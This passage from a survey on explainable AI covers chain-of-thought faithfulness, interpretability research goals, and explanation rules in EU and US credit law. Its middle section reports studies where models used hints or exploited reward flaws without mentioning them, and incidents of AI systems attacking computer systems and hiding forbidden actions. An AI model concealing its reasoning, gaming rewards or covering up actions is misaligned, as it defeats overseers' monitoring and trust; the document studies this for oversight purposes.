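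On this view, how to judge the two accounts of the card network depends on what somebody wants to do with them. An engineer who wants a smaller network only needs to know which neurons to keep, and both accounts might identify those correctly, but a scientist who wants to know which algorithm the network runs can't accept both.

This is the most sensible of the proposals, but if every use can have its own definition, every team can invent a use that suits its technique, much as teams now invent their own benchmarks. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what stakeholders meant, so they propose that people from several disciplines and professions agree on it. That would help in a hospital, where doctors can object to a useless definition, but it is less clear who would object in basic research.

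### When a model explains itself in words

In 2017, Doran and colleagues also argued that even a readable model leaves people to work out the explanation for themselves, and that two people may arrive at different ones. They wanted systems that set out their own line of reasoning. Language models now do this routinely, often in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. This text is easy to read but may not be true, so it is a good case for checking whether tests from other subfields transfer to language models.

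Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of faithfulness for chains of thought. One requires the text to mention whatever influenced the answer. Another requires the answer to depend on the text, which researchers can test by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. A chain of thought can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a hint might lead a model to write a biased argument that never mentions the hint, and the model's answer might then depend on that argument.

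In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. The team corrected for switches that would have happened by chance and checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint.

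Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The team also trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of cases.

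These results may be less worrying for safety than they sound, because a model can use such a simple hint without writing anything down. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a similar experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The chain of thought then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore give overseers good evidence about anything too difficult for a model to do without writing out its steps.

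Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites an OpenAI finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model from 2026 may need no writing to use a hint that a model from 2025 had to work through in writing. Researchers should therefore report the model's name and version with any result of this kind, and repeat the test when the model changes.

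The planted-hint test has a lot in common with tests from other subfields. Like a deletion test for a heatmap, it measures how changing the input affects the output, and its correction for chance switches serves as a null model. But it covers only influences that the researchers thought of planting, so a model that mentioned every planted hint could still leave out an influence that nobody had considered.

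The texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate from a model's internal activity need a different test. Training rewards a pair of language models for accurately turning the activity into text and back, but it doesn't explicitly reward readable or true text. In principle, the two models could use ordinary words as a private code, so accurate reconstruction isn't enough. The team therefore used independent methods to check its findings in individual cases. In another test, AI agents given the texts did better than the baselines at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

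### Full understanding or usefulness

This last test measures whether an explanation is useful, and many researchers who study the inside of networks now see usefulness as their main goal. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

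Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could help solve directly. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends measuring progress on testable tasks that stand in for important safety problems.

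A big advantage of usefulness as a standard is that it lets researchers compare very different methods on the same task. For example, Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. Measuring how well an autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity could not have shown this.

Some researchers still seek a fuller understanding. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence against studying individual neurons. One well-known neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and people could interpret hardly any neurons in the final layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata attributes this mostly to problems with the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and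 no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

If this holds for language models too, full understanding may be closer than most of the field expected. But "easy to interpret" needs its own test, because Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can also be easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. These are good results for something that needs no extra training, though an engineer who already has labelled examples should probably use a classifier.

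The same work shows why usefulness and understanding are hard to separate. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. A model that withholds this knowledge can score as low on a test as one that has forgotten it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, though the methods would have looked successful from test scores alone. Examining the neurons helped them show how the methods do this.

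An investigator has the same difficulty after an incident. Suppose a language model writes software for a bank and leaves a security hole in it. The bank should stop using the model if it did this on purpose, but clearer instructions may be enough if it misunderstood the original ones. The faulty code fits both explanations, and choosing the wrong one could be disastrous. The investigator therefore needs a true explanation and enough evidence to rule out the alternatives, but only for this one action.

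Researchers who aim for usefulness rather than full understanding have less of a model to explain, but in cases like these they still need equally strong evidence for the part they do explain.

### What the subfields can share

The subfields could all state their claims in the same form: for these inputs, changing this thing has this effect. The view that explanations are simpler models fitted to a network leads to the same idea, since people must be able to use such a model to answer specified questions. Stating a claim in this form also makes it easier to see what to compare it with.

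| Subfield | A claim in the shared form | A comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Deleting "lottery" and "jackpot" from this email lowers its spam score by 0.7 | Delete two other words |
| Concept-based explanation | Removing the direction for stripes makes "zebra" less likely for these photographs | Remove a random direction |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Switching off these 20 units removes most of the trees from these pictures | Switch off 20 random units |
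| Human-computer interaction | Giving loan officers this explanation helps them catch more of the model's mistakes | Give other officers the model's advice alone |
| Explanations in words | Removing the professor's remark changes the model's answer to this question | Ask the question twice without the remark and see how often the answer changes |

Every subfield can also follow the same reporting rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how groups of neuroscientists trying to answer the same question got different results from the same brain scans. XAI researchers have just as many choices to make, such as which values SHAP should substitute for missing features or how large an autoencoder should be. They should report which choices they tried, how much the results varied, and where the explanation failed. This takes little work and would expose many of the examples that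 look convincing only because somebody selected them.

The question an explanation should answer has to vary because people use explanations for different purposes, and the threshold for success depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions with a language model but also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones, and one session in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million sessions, it would catch about 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. This monitor is excellent if a second, slower check can review every alarm but unusable if each alarm shuts down a hospital's software, so no field-wide threshold could be right for both uses.

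Explanations also have to suit different audiences, which differ in more than how much mathematics they can follow. Doran and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells a patient in general terms what the tests showed, but takes another doctor through the steps from symptoms to diagnosis. The other doctor can check the reasoning, while the patient usually has to trust that someone has checked it. A standard could let the two explanations differ in detail and wording, as long as the patient's version doesn't contradict what the other doctor was able to check.

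## What laws and official standards now require

Some official texts on explaining automated decisions already bind banks and other companies, while others only give advice. American lending rules contain both requirements and advice. A lender has 30 days after an application is complete to tell the applicant its decision, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rules on refusals from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator. An auditor can check this by comparing two dates. The commentary also states that more than four reasons for a refusal are unlikely to help the applicant, but this is guidance, and a lender who gives five breaks no rule.

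Rules about the quality of an explanation are harder to audit, even when they are binding. The same commentary requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can break this rule, but measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation, so two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions unless the rule also specifies how to measure accuracy.

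### Advice from the standards bodies

The main international document is TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025 by ISO and IEC, the two leading international standards organisations (ISO/IEC, 2025). It gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life, from first idea to retirement. It covers the objectives of ten groups, including users, developers, auditors and the people a system makes decisions about. Its catalogue of methods takes up about 25 pages, and its section on evaluating the explanations about two. A developer who follows this guidance can claim to have chosen a method sensibly, but not to have passed a test.

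In a draft from March 2025, ISO/IEC define explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Explainability is then relative to an audience, as many philosophers recommend. The draft also defines *behavioural accuracy*, which is how closely the system's actual decisions match what an explanation leads people to expect, and *simulatability*, which is people's ability to work out the system's output in their heads from the information they receive. Both could be the basis of a test, but somebody would still have to decide what score is good enough.

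The draft's definition of an explanation is more troubling because it covers both a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a *justification*, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whatever actually caused it. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their address, and the applicant also has debts large enough to warrant a refusal. If the bank mentions only the debts, it has given a justification, which counts as an explanation under the draft but would be a false reason under the American rules.

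Zednik's *Philosophical Contributions on TS6254* describes a project to articulate conditions and best practices of explainability for the ISO document TS6254. ISO standards don't credit individual authors, so the published text doesn't show which passages Zednik influenced. Its attention to different stakeholders fits Zednik's framework, but many other researchers have recommended such attention too.

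DIN SPEC 92001-3, an earlier document from the German standards institute DIN (2023), is also voluntary. It lists more of the qualities a good explanation needs, including fidelity, stability, psychological appropriateness and completeness. It also sets out a design process that goes from requirements analysis to technical design and then validation. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to follow a similar order.

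The US standards agency NIST proposed four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its intended users should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. This is useful because it bears on the question "When can I trust you?" from DARPA's briefing.

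### What the EU's AI Act demands, and when

Two articles of the AI Act concern explanation. Article 13 requires that deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, be able to interpret its output.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as employment and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

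The Act doesn't define "clear and meaningful". The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That would be much stricter than requiring a readable letter, since a person can understand "your credit score was too low" and still have nothing specific to dispute.

Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the article's starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

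One reason for the delay, which the EU was still giving in July 2026, is that the technical standards were late. The EU relies on *harmonised standards*, which turn a law's general demands into technical detail. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, it presumes that a company following the standard complies with the law. If Europe ever sets an official pass mark for explanations, it will probably be in a harmonised standard. Supervision was late too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

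The status of Article 86 is less clear. The amendment doesn't postpone it, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry had given consumers (Sozialministerium, 2025). But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start in December 2027. If a high-risk system is already on the market by then, the amended Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, a bank that keeps its current model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though a court may well read the rules differently.

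### A refusal over ten euros a month

European data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK asked how the company had arrived at the score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. Even if true, this answer didn't tell CK which facts had lowered the score or whether any were wrong. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but it took further litigation to establish what the company had to hand over.

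A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who proposed a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have checked whether the formula the company stated was the one it had used. This proposal is closer to a test of faithfulness than any other in these official texts.

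The Court of Justice of the European Union put more weight on understanding. According to its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. This largely settles the early dispute over whether the binding articles cover individual decisions. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, and neither, according to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, is a detailed description of every step. A complete, accurate circuit diagram of a bank's neural network would therefore not meet the requirement.

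The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which is easy to check. But the Court gave it only as an example, so a company may be able to comply in another way that is harder to check.

CK's case exposes a conflict between making an explanation usable and making it verifiable. The formula and the list of scores would have allowed a thorough check, but most customers couldn't use them. A short description in plain words is easier to use but much harder to verify. The Court's answer to claims of trade secrecy helps a little, because a company that wants to withhold information must show it to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. That authority or court could also compare the information with the customer's version,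 although the summary of the ruling doesn't require this.

### The reasons on an American refusal letter

American lenders have had to give the principal reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the rule is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct errors or improve their finances.

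The duty remains in force, although the official commitment to applying it to AI has weakened. In 2022 the CFPB published a circular confirming that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in 2025, along with much other guidance, but the law and the official commentary did not change.

The commentary requires accuracy but very little detail. A lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so an applicant may learn which factor counted against them but not why. The lender must name the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the CFPB's example, "age of automobile".

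Two methods of selecting the reasons are officially acceptable. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The invented scorecard below shows that the two methods can select different reasons. The applicant scored 35 points in total, and the pass mark is 67.

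| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 28 | 18 | 32 | 22 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 |

If the letter gives two reasons, the first method selects missed payments and length of residence, while the second selects missed payments and income. Both letters are lawful. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one, but it does not define that phrase.

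### A bank's procedure for a more complex model

A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so a lender needs another way to rank them. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise. Several measures of credit history, for example, can form one factor.
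2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using Shapley values with this fixed reference. The score is the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the notice that does best on a particular measure of faithfulness. Let N be the set of k factors that a notice names. Take a group D of factors and replace the applicant's values for them with the reference values. The measure is

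Corr( drop in the score, |N ∩ D| / k )

taken over all such groups, with more weight on groups that contain very few or nearly all of the factors. A notice scores well if replacing more of its factors tends to go with a larger drop.

Their example shows what this measure rewards. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so history and credit use get 2 each. The table compares three possible two-reason notices.

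| Notice | Average Shapley value | Correlation | Drop in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, recent applications | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, short history | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Short history, high credit use | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The bank's procedure selects late payments and recent applications for the notice, so the applicant would have no reason to check the credit bureau's entry for credit use. But if that entry were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

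If factors were ranked by what correcting each one alone would achieve, the notice in this example would list history and credit use, even though correcting both would achieve no more than correcting one. This method would also miss both factors whenever either one is enough for a penalty, as with "lottery" and "jackpot" in the spam filter.

### What the lending rules settle

The law gives some support for comparing a refused applicant with a reference profile close to the pass mark. A refusal letter should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help people see where they fell short. One of the two official methods compares the applicant with people who only just passed, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the support is limited. The bank's procedure allows a reference close to the pass mark, though the researchers' illustration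 uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

The rules don't specify how to treat factors that act together. The Shapley ranking splits a joint effect between the factors to avoid counting it twice, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. If the letter should mainly help applicants find errors, there is a good argument for a different ranking. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using the Shapley ranking still has to justify it, but they don't propose a replacement.

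These gaps let a lender choose the reference, the grouping of features and the number of reasons, and each choice can add an embarrassing factor to the letter or remove one. For example, a lender could include an applicant's address in a broad factor called "residence history", and an examiner looking for ethnic discrimination might never notice that the address was used. An auditor who sees only the finished letters can't tell whether the lender made these choices before or after looking at the results.

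### Where the law supplies a test

The table compares the main requirements of a good explanation with the American lending rules, Article 86 and the ruling in CK's case.

| Requirement | What the law demands | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| It answers the right question for its audience | The reasons for a refusal, the main elements of a decision, or how a company used personal data | Check whether the required content is there |
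| It is true of the model | Factors "actually" scored and procedures "actually applied" | Compare the reasons with two official methods, in American lending only |
| It is true of the world | Nothing | None |
| The evidence rules out rival explanations | Nothing explicit | None |
| People understand it | "Clear and meaningful" or intelligible explanations | The law requires no test with people |

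The empty entry for truth about the world is reasonable for a refusal letter. If a model marked somebody down for the age of their car, the lender should tell them, even if the age of a car is unrelated to whether its owner repays loans.

The omission of rival explanations is more serious. When two lists of reasons fit a refusal equally well, a lender can send the one it prefers and need not tell the applicant or the regulator about the other.

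The easiest gap to close would be the lack of testing for whether people understand the explanations. A regulator could ask lenders to show ordinary people a sample of refusal letters, question them about what each applicant could dispute or change, and check their answers against the model. Letters that give only "length of residence" as the reason would probably do badly.
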